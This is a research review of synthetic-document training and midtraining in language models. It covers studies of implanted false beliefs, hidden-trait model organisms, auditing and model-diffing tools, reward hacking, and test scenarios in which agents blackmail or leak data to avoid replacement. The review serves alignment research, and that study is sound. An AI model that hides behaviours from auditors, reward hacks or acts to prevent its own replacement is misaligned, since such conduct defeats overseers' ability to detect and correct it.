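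A disclaimer in a synthetic document is therefore weak protection against a model learning the false claim. Suppose a researcher wants to teach a model that AI systems do not sabotage their developers, and writes stories about sabotage with a note that nothing of the kind has ever happened. Going by these results, the model could learn the stories as fact despite the note. Documents in which the AI systems behave well throughout seem safer. Text that argues against a claim from beginning to end might work better than a disclaimer, but the experiment didn't test this, since each document still presented the false fact as true below the disclaimer.

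If a label hardly affects what a model learns, developers can mark synthetic documents as synthetic without making the training much less effective, at least when the contents are plausible.

### Recognising fabricated text

The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* objects to synthetic documents about well-behaved AI on the grounds that capable models will recognise them as fabricated. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, and nothing else in the corpus refers to these stories. The post cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggesting that models learn to rely less on documents that look unreliable. It also argues that a model that understands its own situation will need a view of itself that accounts for evidence that its creators tampered with its picture of the world. Fiction offers one such view in the child who discovers that its parents have lied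 to it and rebels, and a model that identified with that child might deceive its developers.

One of the *Alignment Pretraining* researchers replied that there is no empirical evidence for this, and that ordinary post-training seems at least as likely to cause resentment. The researcher added that developers don't need to lie, because they can tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The reply also cites Slocum and colleagues' finding that credible-looking sources made little difference.

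So far, recognising a fabricated document has not stopped a model from learning from it, and Slocum and colleagues have more direct evidence of this too. The original Llama model rated most of their documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning, but still came to believe their contents. Training it beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a description of synthetic-document fine-tuning made no difference.

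The post's author made two points in reply. First, egregious facts are already brittle in Llama 70B, and a larger model with a more consistent picture of the world might treat stories about AI the same way. Second, *Alignment Pretraining* used hundreds of times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues used for each fact. The first point is possible, but the results across model sizes show no sign of it yet. The second is fair, because nobody in the discussion could name a good study of beliefs after synthetic training on that scale. The idea of a resentful model remains speculation, as the post's author admits.

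Another commenter doubted that recognition would matter even in more capable models. A model would have to understand its situation during pretraining or recall the documents in detail much later. By then it would have trained on so much other synthetic text that it would have little reason to single these out.

The objection does matter for late training, because a finished base model can tell a fabricated story from a real one and a model at the start of pretraining can't. If recognising fabrication ever begins to affect learning, it will affect M* more than M′, since M* gets all the documents at the end and M′ gets many of them before it can recognise them as fabricated. Late training would then become a worse substitute as models improve, even if SDF still worked well enough for other purposes.

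### Ordinary knowledge and a changed corpus

A model can pass every belief-depth test and still be a poor substitute for M′. Suppose D′ is the original corpus plus 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450°F. Recipes at 350°F would still greatly outnumber them, so M′, trained from scratch on D′, would probably answer 350°F. M*, which trained on the documents last, answers 450°F, and a deeper belief in that answer would make it a worse substitute for M′.

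If D′ is instead the original corpus with every recipe, cookbook and oven manual rewritten to fit 450°F, M′ would presumably hold the false temperature as firmly as its other beliefs about cooking, and an adversarial probe would find no weakness in that belief. M* would hold it less firmly. The same late-trained model, with the same scores, therefore overshoots the effect of the earlier changed corpus and undershoots the effect of this one.

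The two versions of D′ differ less when the original corpus has little text on the subject, because little of it contradicts the new documents and adding them is nearly the same as rewriting everything relevant. SDF also produces its most convincing beliefs in these cases, so it probably imitates a changed corpus best there. But Baek and colleagues found that the advantage of early training was larger for unfamiliar text, so even in these cases M* may not match M′ exactly.

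The probe results also give a reason to doubt that implanted facts are stored like ordinary ones. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted facts in the adversarial probe's training data so that it couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents or from the end of training. When they left the true facts out, the probe detected more of the false implanted facts about past events. Late training on synthetic documents therefore seems to leave a detectable trace that is separate from whether the model represents a fact as true.

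Part of this mark may come from how the documents were written. The probe relied partly on features related to how normal or conventional something is, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text. Asking a trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact. A generator that presents the facts as unremarkable should reduce this problem, but would not remove any mark left by timing.

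Sutradhar and Roger used a different method on Qwen3-8B. They translated activations from its middle layers into words and counted those related to falsehood, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". These words appeared no more often for an SDF model's own implanted fact than for true statements, but they still appeared for other false facts. This supports the view that the model does not internally represent its implanted fact as false.

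The same models had lost much of their ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, such as a river with a made-up name, although their scores on standard capability tests stayed about the same. A few thousand documents scattered through a corpus of trillions of tokens would probably not cause this loss in M′. So a model can hold one false fact much as it holds a true one and still differ from M′ in what it treats as real.

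Slocum and colleagues describe the ideal as a change "akin to pretraining with an edited corpus", but they make comparisons only with the original model and with facts it already knew, not with a model pretrained on such a corpus. That comparison is affordable for small models. Researchers could pretrain two models of a few billion parameters, one with the false documents spread throughout its corpus and one without, train the second on the same documents at the end, and run the belief-depth tests on both. The experiment should include both plausible and egregious false facts, since the results are likely to differ between them.

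## Traces and damage that late training leaves in a model

Late training on documents can also have effects that are largely unrelated to the model's beliefs, such as a constant tendency to bring up the documents' subject, or replies that become incoherent partway through. M′, trained on the same documents during pretraining, might show none of these effects.

The traces of late training matter for model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give an unwanted trait to study it. Researchers often test an auditing tool by hiding a trait in a model and seeing whether the tool can find it. If the tool only detects traces of late training, it may fail on a model that acquired the same trait during ordinary training.

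### Reading the documents' subject from unrelated text

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after some stage of training. Each layer of the model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations. A researcher can run the same text through both versions and subtract:

δⱼ = hⱼ(after) − hⱼ(before),

where hⱼ is the activation at position j. If training had only changed what the model says about cakes, δ should be close to zero on a web page about football.

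Narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces that can be detected even on unrelated text, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each fine-tuned model and the model it was trained from, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. They interpreted these averages in two ways. They inserted an average into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word and saw which word came out, and they added a multiple of the average to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. For a small Gemma model trained on false facts about baking, the first method gave words such as "Culinary". With the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about a method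 for baking cakes.

The researchers tested this on 33 model organisms, based on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents about a false fact, and the rest on other narrow data, such as risky financial advice. An agent running on GPT-5 received the readouts, could query the models up to five times, and had to say what the extra training was about. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 queries but no readouts. Details were harder to recover. The agent with the readouts earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the organisms, and the other agent did so for 1%.

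For two of the models, the researchers also subtracted the base model's activations instead of the finished assistant's. The difference then included all of the developer's post-training as well as the training on synthetic documents, yet the agent did about as well as before. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace when they examined it alone. A short run on one subject can therefore leave a more detectable trace than the broader training that turns a base model into an assistant.

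An auditor can directly compare the activations of M and M* because M* continues from M. M′ comes from a separate pretraining run, and separate runs generally encode the same ideas in different directions, so subtracting M's activations from those of M′ would be nearly meaningless. The auditor could compare M′ before and after its own post-training, but the documents would have influenced both versions.

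### Diluting the trace

Minder, Dumas and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict them slightly better by representing baking all the time. To check, they took the part of the trained model's activations that lies along δ and replaced it with the original model's:

h̃ = P h(before) + (I − P) h(after), with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

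This made three small models worse at predicting the synthetic documents. Two of them got better at predicting web text, as expected if the bias towards baking helps only with documents about baking. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse at predicting web text, but replacing other directions had about the same effect.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace because a constant lean towards one subject no longer helps the model predict that data. The researchers kept the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and varied the number of web pages added. One page for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the smallest addition of web text removed the trace but also weakened the false belief. The other two models lost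 less of the belief, though one of them still produced a few telltale words.

These results favour the equal mixture that Slocum and colleagues use. Apollo's runs without web text are a poor choice for anyone who plans to study the model's internals afterwards. However, the mixing experiments used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the researchers say they can't rule out other problems that mixing doesn't fix.

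### A trait placed inside normal post-training

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what happens when a model acquires a trait during ordinary training. They gave OLMo and Gemma models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: belief in false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

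Their integrated method modifies one stage of OLMo's post-training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses. The researchers rewrote or added pairs so that the better response showed the quirk, then reran the whole stage. These pairs made up less than 2.5% of about 378,000. For Gemma, whose post-training data are not public, they added a DPO stage using the OLMo data.

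The other six methods add the quirk after that stage has finished. They use DPO on pairs showing the quirk, supervised training on example conversations, or SDF, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. None of the seven methods puts the quirk into pretraining.

A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the training methods produced each quirk about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks from activations on unrelated prompts. Their main tool was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. A separate model guessed the quirk from these descriptions. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models, each of which learned a quirk by imitating another model's responses.

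| How the model acquired its quirk | Average share of correct identifications |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Imitating an integrated DPO model | 4.8% |

On average, the oracle succeeded about four times as often on the directly trained models as on the integrated ones. Integrated models also ranked last or second to last in nearly every comparison that used oracles or steering. But the integrated model with a preference for Italian food was not among the hardest to read with the logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely words.

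The rankings otherwise varied with the quirk, the base model and how the researchers generated the data. SDF was not consistently the easiest method to detect. Three versions of the baking models, trained with the data in different orders, gave similar results, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the differences.

Mixing in unrelated data was much less reliable here than for Minder, Dumas and colleagues. In eight comparisons on OLMo, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose in two, and changed little in four. Matching may be one reason, because web text can weaken the trait along with the trace, as it did in the small Llama model, and training for longer to restore the trait may restore the trace too. The two studies also used different tools and very different amounts of training. Szablewski and colleagues needed at most 1,440 examples for their SDF models,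 while the earlier study used 40,000 documents.

Training a student model to imitate a teacher is an easy way to make the teacher's quirk harder to read in the student. The researchers suggest that the student copies the teacher's ordinary responses without training on the odd documents that gave the teacher its quirk. This resembles Lee and colleagues' finding that a fresh network can copy a model's outputs without inheriting what is hidden in that model's weights. But this doesn't make the student a good stand-in for M′, because an auditor may find the two equally hard to read for different reasons.

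Szablewski and colleagues expect traits to become harder to detect the earlier they enter training. If so, traits in M′ would be harder to detect than even those in the integrated models. Nobody has yet tested this by putting a quirk into pretraining. In their post on *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers say they still expect fully realistic training to give significantly different results from their own method.

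### Auditing larger models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, offer evidence from a model of a more useful size, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They trained copies of it to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Half of the copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 synthetic documents. The documents describe tests in which a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and during audits a system prompt identified the model as PRISM-4. Each copy then had one of two kinds of further training to stop it from disclosing the behaviour, which produced 56 models in all.

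An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs. With the most useful extra tool, another model wrote varied openings and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of as an assistant. This raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. The rate reached 87% or 83% on models trained with synthetic documents, depending on their training against disclosure. The gains were modest on models trained with conversations.

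That tool probably works so well because it gives the model a task much like its last round of document training. M′ would also have trained on documents about PRISM-4, but it would then have trained on a vast range of other text, so it should produce such documents far less often when given an open-ended prompt.

Tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, but made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a tool that instead subtracts the original weights from the new ones and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each matrix. The implanted behaviour is concentrated in those directions in the document-trained models, and the tool substantially beat earlier methods on them. It barely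 improved on the baseline on the conversation-trained models.

SDF does not necessarily make a trait easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match how strongly the models showed each behaviour, and their documents describe the behaviour outright. The documents in *The Model Organism Lottery* only imply the quirk, which may be why SDF didn't stand out there. But an assistant trained last on documents that plainly state how an AI system behaves is likely to be unusually easy to audit.

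### Are model organisms still sound assistants?

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* makes a broader objection, that researchers often damage a model while giving it a trait and so end up studying the trait in a model that no company would release. The post is an informal note from a few weeks of work. It covers the AuditBench models, models trained to play strong characters, and models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data.

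The team's main measure, μ-decisiveness, scores how coherent a model's preferences are, from 0 to 1. It tends to rise with capability among ordinary models. Almost every model organism scored well below the model it came from. Most kept their scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, but they followed instructions less well and predicted web text less accurately.

Arcadia Alignment also found two specific faults in AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, which normally reasons before it answers. One of these models began and ended its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. The document-trained models also brought up their training data when it was irrelevant. One was asked what inspired the author of an unnamed book and replied that it was the communication patterns of PRISM-4, a fictional system. Without the system prompt about PRISM-4, 15.2% of 18,584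 completions mentioned the system or its maker. In a sample of these completions, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt, or about 6% of all completions.

Two replies to the post weaken its case. One of the AuditBench researchers explained that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format with no place for it, which probably caused the broken reasoning. AuditBench's main results used the Llama models. Another commenter called most of the evidence "quite weak", arguing that predicting web text is a poor test of an assistant, that the drops on MMLU were mostly small, and that a model trained to be poetic or humorous should be expected to follow precise instructions less closely. The commenter thought μ-decisiveness might point to something real, and accepted that the quirks were too conspicuous for hard auditing tests.

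The replies are convincing about reasoning and reasonable about benchmarks, but neither explains the unprompted mentions of PRISM-4. Another team replied that it had found similar leakage in many other public model organisms. Its tool ranks a model's completions by how much more likely they are under that model than under a trusted reference model. The team reported an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench and said the tool finds nearly all the behaviours in the document-trained models.

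The dispute is partly about whether these changes make a model worse, and a model that predicts web text less well may still be a perfectly good assistant. Harm matters less for comparing M* with M′, because any change that M′ would not have undergone is an error in the substitute, even if it is harmless. AuditBench can't show how much of this error comes from the documents, because every model was also trained against disclosure afterwards.

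### Gibberish and lost capability

Apollo's models had only the synthetic documents as extra training, so the cause of any damage is clearer. Some replies began normally but didn't stop, running on into random tokens or text that looked like a web document. This happened in 2% to 10% of outputs from gpt-oss-120b but almost never with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Apollo hasn't established why the two differ.

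The likely cause is that plain documents lack chat formatting, including the token that ends an assistant's turn. Adding that token to the end of each document wasn't enough to solve the problem. Apollo found two other remedies that worked, but it currently leaves the problem in its models so that it can measure the effect of the documents alone.

Apollo did not routinely measure capability either. When a reader asked, it tested some of its models on instruction-following and general knowledge and found that performance had fallen. It agreed that training on documents after post-training is far from ideal.

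Another research team told Apollo that it had avoided the loss with Nemotron 3 Super by training on the documents before supervised fine-tuning. It reported that the model was as capable as a baseline trained without the documents. That suggests much of the damage comes from training on the documents last, and that later fine-tuning can prevent or repair it.

### Which experiments are most exposed

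Tests of interpretability and auditing tools are the most vulnerable to this problem, because the tools may detect the marks of late training. A tool that finds a trait in M* may have found only the subject of the documents. A failure is more informative, because a tool that can't find the trait even with those marks present will probably do poorly on M′ too. The odd result with the Italian food quirk means this isn't guaranteed, however.

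Training on the documents before post-training may reduce the problem, but none of these studies examined activations in a model that was trained on the documents and then given a full round of post-training. With OLMo's open data, such an experiment would take fairly little compute at 1 billion parameters. Grafting, which adds the weight change Δ from training on the documents to a finished assistant, is a bad choice for auditing tests because anyone who has the original assistant can subtract its weights and recover Δ exactly.

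Even a low rate of gibberish per step can affect many long agentic tasks. If each of 20 steps independently had a 2% chance of running on into nonsense, about a third of tasks would contain at least one such failure. At 10%, almost nine in ten would. A researcher measuring sabotage could mistake a broken run for sabotage or for a refusal to act.

The side effects of late training matter less in short behavioural comparisons, provided the control model has had similar training. Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model on stories about AI systems that stop when asked, and another on the same number of stories about AI systems in which stopping never comes up. Both copies should suffer roughly the same damage to capability and formatting, so the difference between them mostly reflects the content of the stories. The researcher should still count how often each model mentions its stories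 unprompted, since a model that does so often may also respond to the test as if it were another story.

A readable trace of late training matters least to a developer who only wants a better-behaved assistant, because the trace does users no harm. Damage to the assistant does matter, but the developer can measure it directly on the model it plans to release.

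## Midtraining open-weight base models of 30B to 550B parameters

Much of the damage that synthetic documents do to a finished assistant seems to come from training on them last. A researcher can avoid this by training a base model on the documents and then post-training it into an assistant. Several groups have done this with models of 30 to 550 billion parameters. Their post-training is much lighter than a developer's, but it comes after training on the documents, as it would for M′, the model pretrained on the changed corpus.

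### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

Some developers write a model spec or constitution that describes how an assistant should behave, then fine-tune the model on example conversations that follow it. Usually, more than one principle could explain the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues first train the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, then fine-tune it on the examples.

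Their simplest demonstration used two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model and a set of conversations in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. The researchers first trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American culture. They then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. When the researchers left out the cheese conversations, the documents had less effect.

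The larger test used Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. In it, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges, very unlike this test. Together, the documents and the fine-tuning lowered the average rate of harmful action from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3. Neither stage alone lowered the rates as far. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

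Li and colleagues then held the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Adding the documents helped at every size. For Qwen2.5, it helped about as much as using 40 times as many fine-tuning examples. For Qwen3, the figure was 60 times for examples without written reasoning and 10 times for examples with it. But with the most reasoning examples, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents, as both versions approached zero. The researchers note that the documents might add little to heavy reasoning training, and that harder tests would be needed to find out. A test of fidelity would have the same problem, because if enough post-training brings every model close to zero, M* and M′ will match regardless of what each learned beforehand.

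The wording of the documents mattered too. With a spec that only listed rules, Qwen2.5 misinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while a spec of the same length that added more detailed rules instead cut it to 12%.

Qwen3-32B has no released base version, so the training on documents must have come after the developer's own post-training. That result is better evidence about retraining an existing assistant than about midtraining a base model.

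### A quarantine mode for harmful training data

Fine-tuning data can teach a model a useful skill and a bad habit together. Inoculation prompting is an existing way to keep the skill while limiting the habit. During fine-tuning, the developer uses a system prompt to explicitly request the bad behaviour, then removes the prompt before release. Because the model is following an instruction when it behaves badly, training changes its general character less.

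O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested whether midtraining could supply that explanation in advance. (The lead author also led *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered biology data.) They started from the 120-billion-parameter base model of Nemotron 3 Super and added a new token to its vocabulary, naming a "quarantine" mode. The token had no earlier associations, so the model could learn its meaning only from the documents. Training had three steps:

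1. Midtraining on 600 million tokens. Half were synthetic documents, mostly transcripts of AI systems doing harm inside the mode, with notes explaining that the same systems behave well outside it. The other half was replay data.
2. Fine-tuning on 200,000 ordinary conversations, about 258 million tokens, which never mention the mode.
3. Fine-tuning on 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gives harmful medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. In each, a system prompt places the assistant in the mode.

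The researchers ran the third step five times, once with the original replies and once each with the replies in German, capital letters, verse and Shakespearean English. They wanted the harmless style, but not the harm, to carry over into ordinary use.

The midtraining updated all the weights, but at a peak learning rate of only 10⁻⁶, below the 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ at which NVIDIA had finished annealing. The replay data was text the model had seen in pretraining, though all of it came from a collection on formal logic. The synthetic half of the data contained about one token for every 80,000 in the original pretraining.

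The final tests used a plain system prompt that didn't mention the mode. One, the in-distribution test, measured harmful advice on new questions like those in the third step. Six others covered broader misalignment, such as stating malicious goals or complying with forbidden requests. The matched baseline had no midtraining. The table gives average misalignment rates from 0 to 1.

| Midtraining and test prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
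|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline, plain prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 300 million synthetic tokens, plain prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Second run with 300 million, plain prompt | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 1.8 billion synthetic tokens, plain prompt | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| First run, prompt mentions "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| First run, prompt mentions "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| First run, prompt mentions "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

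Midtraining more than halved both rates. The writing styles still carried over, and scores on eight capability benchmarks varied little. The second run used the same recipe on a new sample of documents and was 5 points worse on harmful advice and 2 points worse on the rest. Two runs give a poor estimate of chance variation, but the main effect is much larger than the differences between the runs.

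Some of the effect had little to do with the documents' content about harm. O'Brien and colleagues also midtrained models on documents in which the mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These models averaged 9 points below the baseline on harmful advice and 13 points below it on broader misalignment. So about a third of the first improvement, and more than half of the second, might come just from learning that a special mode exists.

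Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, did better on harmful advice and about equally well on broader misalignment. These results therefore give a developer little reason to prefer midtraining. They are more useful as evidence that a short midtraining stage can change what a model of this size learns from later fine-tuning.

The misalignment also appeared outside the mode. English words such as "quarantine" and "simulation" in the system prompt brought back much of it, even without the new token. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the same prompts had almost no effect. The model had apparently learned to behave badly in settings that resembled its training prompts, which is a looser rule than the one in the documents. M′ might have learned a tighter rule if the mode had appeared throughout its pretraining, or it might have shown the same misalignment outside the mode.

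### When the harmful training uses reinforcement learning

O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the harmful conversations with reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice. Without any intervention, misalignment rose almost to its maximum. The main midtrained model's misalignment stayed near zero under a plain prompt in every run, whereas inoculation prompting failed in at least one run.

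However, midtraining a second model on 300 million tokens from the same document generator gave much less protection. The researchers suggest that chance partly determines whether midtraining creates a boundary strong enough to survive reinforcement learning. Two such models had looked nearly alike after supervised fine-tuning. Finding out how M* would respond to reinforcement learning therefore requires repeating the midtraining as well as the reinforcement learning, which few budgets allow for models of this size.

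In a second set of runs, the reward also depended on following detailed formatting instructions. The models learned this skill and kept it outside the mode. But formatting instructions had also become a cue for bad behaviour in the midtrained models, which became more misaligned when a test question included them. Models trained with inoculation prompting barely changed.

### One recipe at three sizes

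O'Brien and colleagues applied their supervised recipe to two other Nemotron 3 models, with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. The recipe was not consistently effective in the smaller model. In the larger one, it significantly reduced broader misalignment but did not notably change harmful advice. Documents about harmless topics also worked about as well as documents about unsafe behaviour in the 550-billion-parameter model, which was not the case at 120 billion.

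These results aren't good evidence about the effect of size, because the researchers tuned the recipe only on the 120-billion-parameter model. They chose the number of tokens and the kinds of documents that worked for that model, and the smaller and larger models might both have done better with their own settings. Even so, the results show that a null result at one size doesn't rule out an effect from documents of this kind, and that a successful recipe needs new tests before it is used on another model.

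The amount of text is especially hard to choose. The team trained nine 120-billion-parameter models on 10 million to 1.8 billion synthetic tokens. Ten million tokens had little effect, 300 million worked best, and larger amounts were often worse. One possible reason is that every document describes an AI doing harm and then says the harm is limited to the mode. O'Brien and colleagues cite *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), which found that models struggle to learn negated and conditional statements from text like this. With enough documents, a model may therefore learn the harmful behavior better than it learns to limit that behavior to the mode.

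A researcher imitating a changed corpus therefore can't assume that a larger dose late in training will at least push the model further in the right direction. Tuning a recipe also conflicts with measuring fidelity. It is sensible for a developer to choose the settings with the largest effect, but doing so makes M* an unusually strong case. The researcher would already need M′ to choose the settings that best match it.

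### Overriding what a model has already learned

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried a related idea on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They wanted to prevent the broad misalignment that can follow when a model learns to reward hack, or exploit flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The training also included an equal amount of web text. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating.

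Before reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to have worked, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, kept this view in debate, and was more approving of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models never trained on the documents. Four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the combined misalignment measure, while five without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. In the same setting, inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to that of models that never cheated.

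Jose and Stastny attribute this result to an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour, which the documents had to override. When they wrote documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical stances, which the models did not already strongly associate with it, the models adopted those stances as they learned to cheat. This fits the other results, since Li and colleagues' cheese preferences and O'Brien and colleagues' new token also had no strong existing association to override.

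The failure can't be attributed to the starting checkpoint alone, because the studies also differ in other ways. Jose and Stastny started from a finished assistant and trained only a LoRA adapter. O'Brien and colleagues' training prompts also named the mode in every harmful conversation, whereas Jose and Stastny's model had to apply its new belief without a reminder.

If existing associations are the main obstacle, late training will be least faithful when the changed corpus would have prevented them from forming. If D′ is the original corpus rewritten so that every discussion of reward hacking treats it as harmless, M* would have to override associations that M′ never formed. If D′ instead keeps the critical documents and only adds favourable ones, M′ would have learned from both, and the two models might be closer.

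### Constitutional documents after fuller post-training

Cho and colleagues' 2026 study of constitutional midtraining also used the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super model. One version trained on equal amounts of ordinary pretraining text and documents about a constitution for AI behaviour, and the control trained on the ordinary text alone. Both then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This control is better than O'Brien and colleagues' baseline because it separates the effect of the documents from the effect of further training.

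Nutter and colleagues tested the released models in a scenario where an AI agent can blackmail someone, with 400 samples per model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on the documents blackmailed in 31.5% of samples and the control in 37%. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%. Sampling error could explain the first difference but not the second, which could still reflect chance differences between two training runs. On three other alignment tests after supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on the documents averaged 94 out of 100 and the control averaged 93.

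So the benefit was real on at most one test and barely visible on the others. Nutter and colleagues believe post-training had undone much of midtraining's effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, contrary examples making up just 2% of the fine-tuning data cut a midtrained model's rule-following from 90% to 13%.

Nutter and colleagues also used these checkpoints to test grafting. The grafted model blackmailed in 1.2% of samples after supervised fine-tuning and 0.2% after reinforcement learning. By this measure, the documents lowered blackmail by about 36 and 45 percentage points, but the models that went through post-training after the documents showed drops of only 5.5 and 12.5. Grafting overestimated the drops because it doesn't put the documents' effect through post-training, which weakens it. Nutter and colleagues recommend grafting for finding the direction of an effect before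 midtraining, but these results show that it shouldn't be used to estimate the size.

### How much the order matters

Nutter and colleagues compared the options more directly on Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the other models here, using documents about an AI that cares strongly about animal welfare. They trained one copy of the base model on these documents and then on 200,000 post-training examples. They trained a control on ordinary text before the same post-training, then added the documents to the finished control, either by direct training or by grafting.

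On a 100-point scale for how strongly a model showed the trait, the control scored 29 and the copy midtrained on the documents scored 46. Direct training on the assistant gave 66 and grafting gave 72, so both shortcuts raised the score more than twice as much as midtraining did. Direct training also reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics to 3%, compared with 82% for the control, 65% for the graft and 92% for the midtrained model.

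The midtrained model was also the only one with almost no reality drift, Nutter and colleagues' term for treating unrelated invented things, such as a made-up drug, as real. Sutradhar and Roger saw a similar effect in assistants trained on documents. The drift now seems to result largely from adding the documents after post-training, so a researcher who needs M* to have normal beliefs about everything else has good reason to midtrain instead.

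Experiments on Olmo 3 32B support this. Nutter and colleagues trained one adapter on the checkpoint from before post-training and others on later checkpoints, then applied each to the finished assistant. The early adapter left the consistency of the model's preferences intact (63 on a 100-point scale, against 61 for the original), while the later ones lowered it to between 32 and 44. But the early adapter produced a weaker trait than direct training on the assistant (42 against 57), the reverse of the result on Qwen3-14B. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the largest model they tried at 284 billion parameters, grafting damaged the model's preferences less than direct training did and produced the trait about as strongly. They did only one training run of each and had no freshly post-trained model for comparison.

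### No from-scratch model for comparison

No study of a model above 30 billion parameters appears to include a version pretrained from scratch on the changed corpus. The experiments at this scale compare M* with M, or with a control midtrained on other text. They show that documents added before post-training can change the finished assistant, sometimes a great deal, but they don't measure how much the same documents would have affected M′.

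Fidelity at this scale is therefore inferred from small models, whose results disagree. Tice and colleagues found that a late continuation nearly matched training on aligned documents throughout, but Minder and colleagues found that late training gave no benefit on AI risk dilemmas and fell further behind at the larger of their two scales. Nemotron 3 Super has about 40 times as many parameters as the larger of Minder and colleagues' models and trained on 50 times as many tokens. Neither result can be safely extended that far, particularly when one recipe gives such different results within the Nemotron family.

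I expect late training to be most faithful when its documents cover the tested situations and teach something the model has no strong prior about, and when post-training doesn't counteract it.

 

Researchers could get some evidence on whether timing matters without pretraining a large model from scratch. Using the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, they could add the same documents halfway through pretraining in one branch and at the end in another, then give both the same post-training. If the timing made little difference, adding documents late would be easier to trust as a substitute for including them from the start, at least at that size. A large difference would show that timing still matters there. Minder and colleagues call larger models the most important next step for their own method and say they are already working on it.

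## Stress tests of midtraining on models of up to 110B parameters

Midtraining results can look strong until the post-training data contains something that conflicts with the midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues looked for conditions under which such results break down, and found several. Their study doesn't include M′, the model pretrained on the changed corpus, so it can't show directly whether M′ would have held up better.

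### An invented job with two motives

The researchers midtrained Google's Gemma 3 base models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture of experts with 110.5 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Each model went through three stages:

1. midtraining of all the weights on synthetic documents, with an equal amount of replay data from Olmo 3's midtraining mixture;
2. instruction fine-tuning on about 100 million tokens of Olmo 3's conversation data;
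3. task fine-tuning, with LoRA, on 8,192 short examples of a particular job.

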